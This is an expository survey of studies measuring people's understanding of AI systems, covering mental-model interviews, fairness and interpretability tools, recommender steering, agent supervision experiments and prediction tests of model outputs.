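Workers did change their beliefs about inputs. They named fewer sensors as the weeks passed, but the number they got right stayed about the same, at 2.1 in the first week and 2.0 in the last, so their beliefs became more sound but no more complete. Some of the corrections were accidental. One worker correctly ruled out cameras because they seemed "too Big Brother". Another wrongly ruled out sound because the display had not changed after she talked in her manager's office. Scoring only their conclusions would credit the first worker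 and not the second, although only the second had run a test.

The overall structure of people's models hardly changed, and the list of influential inputs made no visible difference. This is not very surprising, because the list did not explain how the system combined the inputs. Tullio and colleagues take the stability as a sign that their interviews were reliable, but it could also have arisen because people who have explained their theory to an interviewer tend to repeat it the next week. The study covered only eight workers in one university department, so it can't show which explanation is right. Still, the case of the manual control shows that a person can fit weeks of contrary evidence into a false model.

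### Two tests from 2026

Verheyden and colleagues found no validated test of how well people understand fairness measures, so they built their own for the dashboard described in the previous section. The test has nine questions worth 12.5 points in total. Fact questions ask what terms mean (2 points), simulation questions ask what the dashboard would show if something changed (4.5 points), and articulation questions ask for free explanations (6 points). Most of the points concern the overall fairness score, a weighted sum of four fairness measures. The researchers chose the formula themselves, so they had an exact answer key.

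The test mixed open and multiple-choice questions because multiple-choice questions can overstate what people know. A person may recognize the right answer without being able to produce it, or may simply guess. Six of the nine questions were open, and the others had at least four options plus "I don't know". Two researchers independently scored a tenth of the open answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.728, before one of them scored the rest. Open questions can understate what people know, and some participants lost points because they were hesitant, even though their other answers showed insight.

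The small rise in scores after people used the dashboard was statistically significant. But everyone took the same test twice and there was no comparison group without the dashboard, so practice with the questions could explain some or all of the rise. The scores also did not predict who could find the most disadvantaged group, which 42 of the 70 participants did. Verheyden and colleagues attribute this to the dashboard showing at a glance which groups do worst, so people can point to one without understanding the measures. Some participants who were marked wrong may have found the group but described it unclearly, since 14 people gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female".

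*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of test. It is a website that lets people without training in AI research look inside a large language model. It shows which words the model's internal state is closest to at each layer as the model processes a prompt. Users can also copy an internal state from one prompt into another, which is called activation patching. In one example, the model completes a sentence about the Colosseum's city with "Rome", but answers "Paris" after the user copies in a state from a similar sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

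Sixty-one non-experts used either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool that shows the parts of a language model. They then took a test of 13 multiple-choice questions. One question was why a chatbot might cite a court case that does not exist. The correct answer was that the model had predicted likely text, just as it does when it produces a true statement. Another was what a chatbot produces when it explains its own earlier answer. The correct answer was newly generated text, which need not match the steps that led to the earlier answer.

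The 32 people who used PatchLens got 7.44 questions right on average, and the 29 who used Transformer Explainer got 8.66. The difference is inconclusive because its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 questions in favor of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favor of PatchLens. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores don't show how much either group learned.

Guessing inflates the scores. Each question had four options, so a person who knew nothing would get 3.25 right on average. If people either knew an answer or guessed blindly, 7.44 correct answers correspond to about 5.6 known ones, and 8.66 to about 7.2. The true figures may be lower, since people can often rule out an option or two before guessing.

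The wording of one question also favored the Transformer Explainer group. It asked what changes inside a model when a user includes examples in a prompt, and three of the four options, including the correct one, mentioned the model's "weights", the numbers it learned in training. Transformer Explainer teaches this term, but the PatchLens lessons do not. A PatchLens user could have understood that examples in a prompt leave the model unchanged and still have answered incorrectly because the term was unfamiliar. Without this question, the gap shrinks from 1.22 to 0.91.

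To make the test fair to both groups, Lincroft and colleagues covered only what either tool could teach. The test therefore did not check whether people could follow how a model arrives at a particular output, which is what distinguishes PatchLens. It measured general knowledge of language models, and one question, which asked people to pick out generative AI from a list that included a spam filter, was hardly about how they work. The percentages also can't be compared with those from the fairness dashboard. PatchLens users answered 57% of their questions correctly, but this does not mean that they understood language models better than the dashboard's users understood fairness measures.

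### When no one has a complete answer key

Even for the door displays, there was no complete and readable account of the system to check workers' answers against. The trained system relied on some features that Tullio and colleagues found hard to interpret, so they showed workers only those that were both important and understandable. For one manager, the full system was 98.2% accurate, but the displayed features alone gave only 86.5% accuracy, so a worker who learned all of them would still have had an incomplete account of the system.

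Developers of large neural networks lack a complete account of how they work too. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behavior by its internal computations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), their explanations are often incomplete, and it is hard to tell whether a computation they have found produces a behavior by itself or only together with others. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

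Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of its models, but now gives priority to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). These decisions about priorities do not prove that a full account of a model's workings is impossible, but a researcher who wants to test users now cannot wait for one.

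Researchers can still score several kinds of knowledge about such a system. Some facts follow from its design. A language model of the kind in the PatchLens test produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, taking all the text so far as input each time. Other facts concern the software around the model. For example, a chatbot with a "memory" feature may work by adding text from old conversations to the new input. Sanchez and colleagues describe a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's "ignore" list, and who may therefore send confidential data to another company. Researchers can check such a belief against the product.

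If a language model replaces the decision tree in the hiring system, nobody can write out its rule, but experiments can still test claims about it. A researcher can submit the same 100 résumés with and without a year of parental leave and count how often the rank changes. If it often does, a manager who says that parental leave affects the ranking is right about those résumés. Activation patching can similarly settle some claims about the model's internal workings, but only narrow ones. In the Colosseum example, it shows that the state at one point in the model was enough to change one answer. The same information may also exist elsewhere in the model, and another pair of prompts may give a different result.

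Some answers will remain open to dispute. One PatchLens question asks how a chatbot with no search tool arrived at a correct answer. The correct option is that it generated the answer from patterns in its training without looking anything up. A wrong option is that it applied facts and rules memorized in training. A well-informed participant could defend that option, because Lincroft and colleagues themselves cite research that located and edited factual associations inside a language model.

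An answer key for a large model needs to mark each statement as true, false or unsettled. Unsettled statements should not count for or against a participant, though the researcher should report how many there were. The researcher can then score soundness on the remaining statements. Completeness is harder to score because no one knows how many statements a full account would contain. A researcher can calculate it only against a list written in advance, such as ten facts about how the model generates text, and should publish the list with the score.

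## Testing whether people can steer and correct a system

Researchers can test operational understanding without a complete account of what happens inside the system, which nobody can give for a large language model. They can give a user a goal and check whether the user gets the system to meet it. Researchers ask people which action would produce a certain result, log how they use the controls, count the errors they find and fix, or time them.

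The first method uses scenario questions, which describe a goal and offer several actions. A researcher might tell the hiring manager that an applicant's file has the wrong start date for her job, and ask how to get the applicant ranked using the correct date. The options could be to move her up the list by hand, correct the date and run the ranking again, raise her test score, or add a comment to the file. The researcher can find the correct answer by trying all four. Scenario questions are quick to score, and everyone faces the same situations, which rarely happens when people use a system freely. But as with other multiple-choice questions, the scores can overstate what people know, and a manager who picks the correct answer may still be unable to find the date field.

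### Five days with a music recommender

Kulesza and colleagues used scenario questions in their 2012 experiment with AuPair, the internet radio service described in the first section. They randomly divided 62 people, only one of whom knew any computer science, into two groups. Both groups had a 15-minute tutorial on using AuPair, which covered tasks such as creating a station and restarting playback. One group, the structural group, also had 15 minutes on how AuPair works. They learned how it finds similar artists, which features of a song it can detect, and how it extracts those features from audio files.

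Everyone then answered six scenario questions. In one, they chose which of four actions would best get a station to play more music by artists similar to the Beatles. Participants also reported how many of the four options they could rule out, which gave each answer a confidence score from 1 to 4. For the next five days they used AuPair as they liked, for at least two hours in total, while it logged their actions. They then answered the same questions again, without having learned which of their first answers were right.

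Each correct answer counted as +1 and each incorrect one as −1, multiplied by the participant's confidence. The total could therefore range from −24, for someone who was always sure and always wrong, to +24. The formula can rank a cautious person with no mistakes below a bolder person with two. Six correct answers at confidence 1 score 6, while four correct answers at confidence 3 and two incorrect answers at confidence 2 score 4 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 8. A person who guessed blindly at confidence 1 would average −3 rather than zero, because three guesses in four would be wrong.

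The structural group scored higher on both the first day (p = .004) and the last (p < .001), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the tutorials had no effect. The result was nearly the same when Kulesza and colleagues left confidence out of the score. Neither group's average changed significantly over the five days, so using AuPair did not noticeably improve people's answers. However, the group without structural training became more confident. Its average rating of its own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, while the structural group's went from 5.6 to 5.3.

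It is less clear whether higher scores helped anyone get better music. Only listeners can judge whether a playlist suits them, so Kulesza and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were and whether adjusting the station had been worth the effort. They compared these ratings and the logs with each person's final score and improvement between the two tests.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
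| Final score and satisfaction | No reliable link (R² = .02, p = .272) |
| Improvement and satisfaction | Not quite significant (R² = .06, p = .053) |
| Improvement and whether the effort seemed worthwhile | Weak link (R² = .07, p = .041) |
| Improvement and number of control actions, structural group | Moderate link (r = .39, p = .031) |
| Improvement and number of control actions, other group | No link (r = .01, p = .952) |
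| Improvement and time spent with AuPair | Weak negative link (r = −.27, p = .032) |

An R² of .07 means improvement accounted for 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that better mental models had probably made people better at adjusting the recommender, but the evidence is thin. They reported nine tests of this kind without correcting for their number. A standard correction would leave only one significant result, a link between two of the participants' own ratings. Improvement is also a noisy measure, because it is the difference between scores on two six-question tests, and the groups' average scores barely changed.

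The logs are also hard to interpret. The "control actions" included asking for the next song, which people also do when they are bored. The time measure included listening, so the people who improved most may have played less music. Kulesza and colleagues considered whether using the controls had improved people's answers, rather than the reverse. They thought this unlikely because the group without structural training showed no link between the two. But the difference between the two groups' correlations could easily be due to chance (p is about .13).

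Later work on medical prediction models does not settle whether steering a system teaches people how it works. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) compared experts who steered a model manually with experts who used automated steering. Scores on an objective test of understanding rose significantly in the manual group (p = .019) but not in the automated group (p = .093). The two groups' gains did not differ significantly (p = .68), so the study is not good evidence that manual control taught people more.

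### What the scenario score measured

Kulesza and colleagues interpreted the score as a measure of how sound a person's mental model was, and took the higher scores as evidence that the longer tutorial had produced sound structural models. But the questions were about which action to take, and a listener can know that "Merseybeat" steers the station better than "oldies" without knowing why. The questions were a better test of operational understanding, though they tested what people knew about the controls, not whether they could use them.

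The content of the extra tutorial makes this problem worse. Kulesza and colleagues chose it by going through each action a user could take and describing how the recommender responds. Kieras's control-panel experiment suggests that this is the most useful part of a system's workings to teach, but teaching it means the structural group may have heard something close to the answers. The group's higher scores could reflect a more thorough lesson on the controls.

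The structural group also had twice as much instruction. Hands-on practice was equal, but 15 more minutes with a researcher could have made people more attentive or given them more time to learn the basics. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning how AuPair works from the effect of a longer lesson.

A cleaner design would give everyone the same 15-minute lesson on the controls. For the next 15 minutes, half the participants would learn how AuPair works, and the other half would see more examples of using the controls. Both groups would then take two separately scored tests, one with scenario questions and one on AuPair's workings, such as how it determines that two artists are similar.

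The study would also need a task with an objective result. The researcher could give everyone the same station and ask for songs by Liverpool bands of the 1960s. If 4 of 20 songs fit the request before a participant adjusts the station and 13 of 20 fit afterwards, the participant has gained 9 songs. If the group that studied the workings did better on both the workings test and this task, structural understanding probably helped. If it did better only on the workings test, the extra knowledge made no visible difference to control. The task should include some goals that neither lesson covered, because the older experiments found the clearest benefits of structural understanding on unfamiliar problems.

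### An assigned goal

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) used an assigned goal of this kind in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They also cited the AuPair study as having found a linear correlation between the quality of people's mental models and their ability to control the system. The AuPair study had instead found a weak link between improvement in the score and people's opinion of whether their effort was worthwhile.

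In the 2015 experiment, 77 people had 30 minutes to make a program sort messages about hockey and baseball as accurately as possible. The program started with only ten labeled messages. The 37 people in the comparison group could correct it only by labeling more messages. The other 40 used EluciDebug, which also showed them the words behind each prediction and let them add words, remove them or change their importance.

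The researchers measured control with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of messages sorted into a folder that belong there, and recall is the share of messages belonging in a folder that the program puts there. For example, a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.90 give an F1 of 2 × 0.80 × 0.90 / (0.80 + 0.90), or about 0.85. EluciDebug users reached an average F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.77 in the other group, and each of their corrections improved F1 about twice as much as the other group's.

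This is a much better measure of control than satisfaction, but the result depends on how the researchers set up the program. It based its predictions on a small set of words, starting with ten. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the labeled messages, the comparison group scored higher, at 0.94 against 0.87. Its members had labeled an average of 182 messages, compared with 47 for EluciDebug users, and the program could make better use of all those labels with the larger set of words.

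In a separate test, people had to explain the program's predictions for 12 short messages. EluciDebug users scored 15.8 out of 24 and the comparison group scored 10.4. However, EluciDebug users had a list of the program's important words beside them during the test, and most of their advantage came from words that people would not normally associate with the topic. Across all 77 people, test scores correlated weakly with F1 (ρ = .28, p = .013), but this may only reflect the difference between the groups, since one group did better on both measures. EluciDebug users had both better controls and more information, so the experiment doesn't show that understanding the program made them better at correcting it.

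### Supervising an agent in a spreadsheet

AI agents carry out many steps by themselves, such as writing a program or filling in a spreadsheet. Steering one mostly means checking its work and asking for changes. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* using PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel. PISTA stops after each important change, shows the formula it used, explains the step and lets the user correct that step alone. Sixteen people each did two financial tasks, one with PISTA and one with a plain version that made all its changes at once and then summarized them.

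| Measure | PISTA | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of explanation (coded statements) | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Issues detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Share of subtasks completed | 53% | 50% |
| Average length of a prompt | 12.9 words | 27.6 words |

To measure depth, the researchers asked participants after each task what the agent had done and why. They counted statements that named a step or result, gave a mechanism, mentioned a formula, pointed out an error or specified a cell, column or value. The difference was statistically significant (p = .015), but they did not check whether the statements were true, and people who talk more can score higher. PISTA users had just read the agent's own explanations, so they may have repeated some of them. Even a perfect answer would show only that a person knew what the agent had done to this spreadsheet, not that they knew how it chooses its steps.

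*AgentGUI* (2026) avoided the coding problem by asking 14 or 15 questions with definite answers about each run of an agent, for example about its output files and how it had spent its time. Eight people got 93% right with a new display and 80% with an existing one. They could look up the answers while answering, so the test measured how easily they found information about a run as well as how well they understood it.

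The count of issues in the spreadsheet study is even harder to interpret. It includes issues that the tool pointed out as well as those the user noticed, and Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between the two versions. They also did not plant a fixed number of errors, so two detected issues could be all of them in one session and a small fraction in another. They list the number of issues fixed as a measure but give no result for it, so the study does not show whether PISTA users corrected more of what they found. The share of subtasks completed was almost the same with both versions, although with 16 people only a large difference would have been clear. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge that they relied more on people's ratings of their own control than on objective performance, partly because researchers have no established objective measure of how well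 a person steers an agent.

### Errors found and fixed

When researchers plant the errors themselves, they know how many there are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

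In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a canceled charge would not reveal it. Dissanayake and colleagues used the logs to see how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Number of the 71 hidden-defect tasks |
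|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such targeted checks, for a total of 28 of 71 (39%). The stages show why the other 43 attempts failed. In 23 cases, people made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five, they misread the evidence in front of them, and in four, they recognized the defect but could not fix it. People in the first group need to learn what to check, while those in the last need programming help.

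Participants' scores also depended on features of the test. They fixed 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. The overall rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. People also fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, so the effect is uncertain, but researchers should still vary the order of the errors.

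Testers should count false alarms as well as fixed errors, because a manager who flagged every file would detect every error but be no use as an overseer. Suppose a hiring manager reviews 20 files, 5 of which the system has misread. She notices 4 of the misread files and corrects 3 of them, but she also overrides 3 of the 15 that the system read correctly. Her detection rate is 80%, her correction rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate is 20%.

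In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had twelve people judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers from a web-browsing agent. Each person used both a standard record of the agent's steps and a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy was 73% with the standard record and 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgments out of 48 per display. The published averages for each kind of judgment imply that the new display did not help people catch more errors, since they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers.

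Correction scores also measure knowledge of the subject. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, whereas experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants could judge the Python code without knowing anything about the agent that wrote it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners outside the laboratory also often work out what an agent has done by examining its output, without knowing beforehand how it works. To separate skill with the agent from skill at the task, a researcher could also have participants look for defects in code that a person wrote. Someone who does equally badly on both probably needs to learn more programming, and a lesson about the agent is unlikely to help much.

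### Time and logged actions

Faster work can be a sign of skill or of carelessness, so time is informative only alongside the result. In the coding experiment, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. With Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds instead of 271. That looks like an improvement because they reached the right judgment sooner, but with so few people the difference could be chance. An average that covers only successful attempts can also mislead, because one group may have succeeded only on the easy tasks.

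Activity logs have similar problems. Dissanayake and colleagues found that keystroke rate and cursor distance did not distinguish people who fixed hidden defects from those who missed them. Those who fixed them spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking, and counting clicks as engagement would have missed this difference.

The number of corrections a user makes also depends on how often the agent goes wrong. *SWE-Together* (2026) scores coding agents by adding the number of explicit corrections from simulated users to 0.2 times the number of "nudges", which express doubt without saying that anything is wrong. Three corrections and five nudges give a score of 4, and a higher score counts against the agent. In a study of human users, a score of 4 might come from a vigilant person with a good agent or an inattentive person with a bad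 one. To compare people by this score, a researcher therefore has to have them all supervise the same recorded run, or at least runs with the same planted errors.

Approvals are even weaker evidence. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so a careful user would approve nearly all of them, as would someone who never reads them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who accepted an agent's changes automatically understood the resulting code less well than people who reviewed each file. The comparison was exploratory, and people chose how to review, so those who found the code hard to follow may have been more likely to accept it unread. To learn anything from approvals, a researcher would have to plant some harmful requests among the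 safe ones and count how many of each the user refuses.

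## Testing whether people can predict a system's output

A user who refuses a harmful request is judging an action that the agent has already proposed. Researchers can also ask people to say in advance what a system will do. In forward simulation, people predict what the AI will output for a given input. Suppose a hiring system answers yes or no to the question of whether an applicant meets a job's requirements. A test of how well a hiring manager can predict it has four steps:

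1. The researcher describes the task and sometimes gives a general account of how the system works.
2. The manager reads an applicant's file and predicts the system's answer. She then sees the real answer, along with an explanation if the study is testing one. She does this for, say, 20 training files.
3. She reads 20 new files and predicts the answers, but no longer finds out what the system said.
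4. The researcher divides the number of predictions that match the system's answers by the number of files. If 15 of 20 match, her accuracy is 75%.

A prediction is correct if it matches the system's answer, even if the system was wrong about the applicant.

In counterfactual simulation, the manager sees a file and the system's answer to it, then predicts the answer to an altered version. For example, if the system rejected an applicant with two years of experience, the manager predicts whether it would still reject her if she had four. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, trace both tests to a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim, who wanted people to edit an input themselves to change the output. Hase and Bansal instead had people predict the effect of a ready-made edit, which is easier to do with many cases.

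### What a good prediction is evidence of

Researchers disagree about which kind of understanding these tests measure. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues count prediction as functional, or operational, understanding. Hase and Bansal take it as a sign that a person understands why a model produces its outputs, which is structural understanding.

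A manager who can predict the system's answers knows which files she will need to check herself, and one who knows the system's rule can apply it to a new file. Either kind of understanding should raise her score on a prediction test, but a high score proves neither. If the system favors long experience and most applicants who have it are over 40, she can score well by predicting yes for older applicants, even though the system never uses age. She may also predict a rejection without knowing how to override it. A low score is inconclusive too, because she may know the rule but find it too complicated to apply in her head.

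### How high a score has to be

Someone who guesses on 20 questions with two possible answers each gets 10 right on average, but often does better. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses, and 21,700 of them contain at least 15 right guesses. A guesser therefore scores 15 or more about 2% of the time, and 14 or more about 6% of the time, so 15 is the lowest score that a guesser reaches less than 5% of the time.

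This threshold misses many people who have learned something. A manager who can predict 70% of the system's answers will reach 15 of 20 only about 42% of the time. With 40 cases the threshold is 26, and she will reach it about 80% of the time. Group averages are more sensitive. If 50 people were all guessing, they would average 11 or more of 20 less than 1 time in 1,000, even though any one guesser has a 41% chance of scoring at least 11.

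Doing better than a coin flip is also too low a standard. If the system says yes to 80% of applicants, a manager who always predicts yes will score 80%. If the system is right 75% of the time, a manager who judges every applicant correctly and ignores the system will score 75%. Both would reach the threshold of 15 without knowing anything about the system. The table gives their expected scores on three sets of 20 files.

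| Strategy | Yes to 16 files, right on 15 | Yes to 10 files, right on 15 | Yes to 10 files, right on 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always predict yes | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Judge the applicant correctly and ignore the system | 15 | 15 | 10 |

To get the last column, the researcher picks five files of each kind: correct yes, wrong yes, correct no and wrong no. None of the three strategies then does better than chance.

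However, a balanced test, with equal numbers of correct answers and errors, does not resemble ordinary use. Suppose a manager predicts 80% of the system's correct answers and 40% of its errors. She scores 60% on the balanced test. If the system is right 90% of the time at work, she would predict 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of its answers there. Researchers should therefore publish the scores for correct answers and errors separately. If half the training files are also errors, researchers should tell participants that the real system errs less often. Otherwise, participants may underestimate its accuracy.

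### Explanations that give the answer away

To find out whether an explanation helped, a study needs a comparison group that sees the same cases and outputs but not the explanation. It also has to prevent the explanation from revealing the answer during the test. An explanation that consisted only of the system's answer would let everyone score perfectly without learning anything about how the system works. Real explanations can come close to this. For example, LIME, a widely used method that lists the features that counted most for or against an output, also gives the predicted probability of that output.

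*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) runs into both problems. Participants predicted a model's output on 20 texts from each of two datasets, chosen so that the models were right on 80% to 90% of them. Anyone who ignored the model and classified the texts correctly would have scored about 80% to 90%. Participants could also see an explanation of how much each concept contributed to the classification, so some may have read the answer from it.

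The simplest remedy is to show explanations only with the training cases. The test then partly measures memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble retaining what they had learned. Researchers can instead design an explanation that does not determine the answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a heat map that marked the decisive part of a curve but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley.

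### Predicting a model of apartment prices

An early large study measured prediction in dollars. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups and asked them about apartments in New York. Four groups had help from a model that used either two or eight features of an apartment, with its formula either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. All four versions of the model gave the same price for each ordinary apartment, so only the presentation differed.

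The two-feature formula was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it gives $1,015,000, which participants saw rounded to $1 million. A participant who expected the model to predict $900,000 would be wrong by $100,000.

After training on ten apartments, participants predicted the model's price for ten new ones. People who saw the two-feature formula came closest (p < .001), while people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even though they had a complete description of the model in front of them. The two-feature group could also see its formula during the test, so its result could reflect easy arithmetic rather than learning. But in a later pilot, people gave their own estimate of each apartment's price before they saw the formula again, and those who had been using the two-feature version gave estimates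 closer to the model's, probably because they had learned some of the formula.

Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people shown the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people given the eight-feature model without a formula. Everyone would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model gave an unreasonable price of $1,516,000. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who could not (p = .003).

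People without a formula tended to expect a lower price from the model for this apartment, apparently because they assumed it would account for the odd layout. Their knowledge of apartments made them worse at predicting the model's price, but it may have helped them correct it, since they could still see their low guess when they estimated the price themselves.

The weaker correction appeared again with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. It did not appear in a third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. It appeared again in a fourth, but when people were warned about the unusual layout, those who saw the formula did not differ significantly from those who didn't. The visible formula may therefore have distracted people from the apartment, and the harm depended on how the researchers set up the task.

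### Adding the controls

Hase and Bansal combined several of the remedies in one study. They included equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs of each kind, kept the explained cases separate from the forward-simulation test cases, and had participants predict every case so that nobody could skip the hard ones. The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten took a second test, and the researchers excluded three tests, which left 39 tests and 2,166 predictions.

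One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal data to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students saw 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again, so each student's first round served as the baseline for the second.

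Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, from an average of about 71% (p = .014). Prototype explanations, which point to a similar known example, raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, from about 63% (p = .032). The other 18 published comparisons were not significant.

The support is weak even for the two successes, because with 20 comparisons, one would be significant on average even if no explanation had any effect. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could also have missed useful effects. Practice could have contributed to the gains, because everyone saw the same examples and test cases twice and always had the explanations the second time. But many of the changes were close to zero, which suggests that practice alone did not help much.

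In one example from the counterfactual test, only 7 of 13 predictions were correct after people saw explanations. The model had rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When "bittersweet" was changed to "teary" and the ending to "vibrant with devoid events", the model's answer changed to negative. According to one explanation, the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating, but this gave readers no information about how the model would rate a review without the word.

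### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, gave each participant only one kind of explanation, so that nobody could benefit from seeing the same cases twice. The explanations were heat maps highlighting the parts of an image that mattered most to an image classifier. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heat maps. They could look back at the training images, so they had less to remember. The researchers recruited 1,150 people, and the results for the three main tasks cover 723 who passed their checks, about 30 in each group.

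In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts could not easily tell apart. In the third, it often confused two species of fox. Half the classifier's outputs were wrong in the two animal tasks. Colin and colleagues did not balance the leaf task this way because they did not expect participants to know botany. One group in each task saw a heat map unrelated to the classifier, to check whether any colorful picture would make people pay more attention.

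The table averages accuracy over the three rounds for two of the six methods they tested.

| What participants saw in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heat map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Unrelated heat map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM helped most with the wolves (p < .001). Saliency was one of the weakest methods with the wolves but among the best with the leaves (p = .004). No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows people where to look but not what to look for. A heat map that highlights the background is enough for people to notice the snow, but one that highlights the ears doesn't show which ear shape makes the classifier choose one fox over the other. They also found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked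 more alike. This finding fits their suggestion, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

Researchers would have recommended Grad-CAM if they had used only the wolves, but would have concluded that heat maps are useless if they had used only the foxes. A prediction score depends on the system and the set of cases as well as the explanation, so researchers need several tasks before they can say much about the explanation alone.

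### Predicting language models

For a language model, the natural explanation to test is its own account of its answer. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, first without GPT-4's explanation of the original answer and then with it. The researchers used seven types of change and collected 100 predictions for each type in each round.

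| Change to the question | Example of a changed question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different quantity | Do *some* birds fly? (instead of *all*) | 82% | 84% |
| Added context | Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? | 76% | 82% |
| Different key term | Could a cheetah outrun a *sports car*? (instead of a *car*) | 76% | 80% |
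| Different premise | If France had a president instead of a king, would the president visit Berlin? | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 3.3 | (varied) | 46% to 58% | 47% to 58% |

With explanations, overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which may be due to chance. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The kind of question affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the kind of question. When a changed question was almost the same as the original, many people predicted the same answer and were right. Hase and Bansal had prevented this by ensuring that half of their altered cases changed the model's output.

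The participants' written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion that they can apply to the changed question and that GPT-4 applies too. Sometimes a plausible detail misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the study can't show how well people predict the output of current models.

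Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but people may misjudge what that text reveals. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which step in such a text had influenced a later one, and checked the answers by experiment. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where people largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

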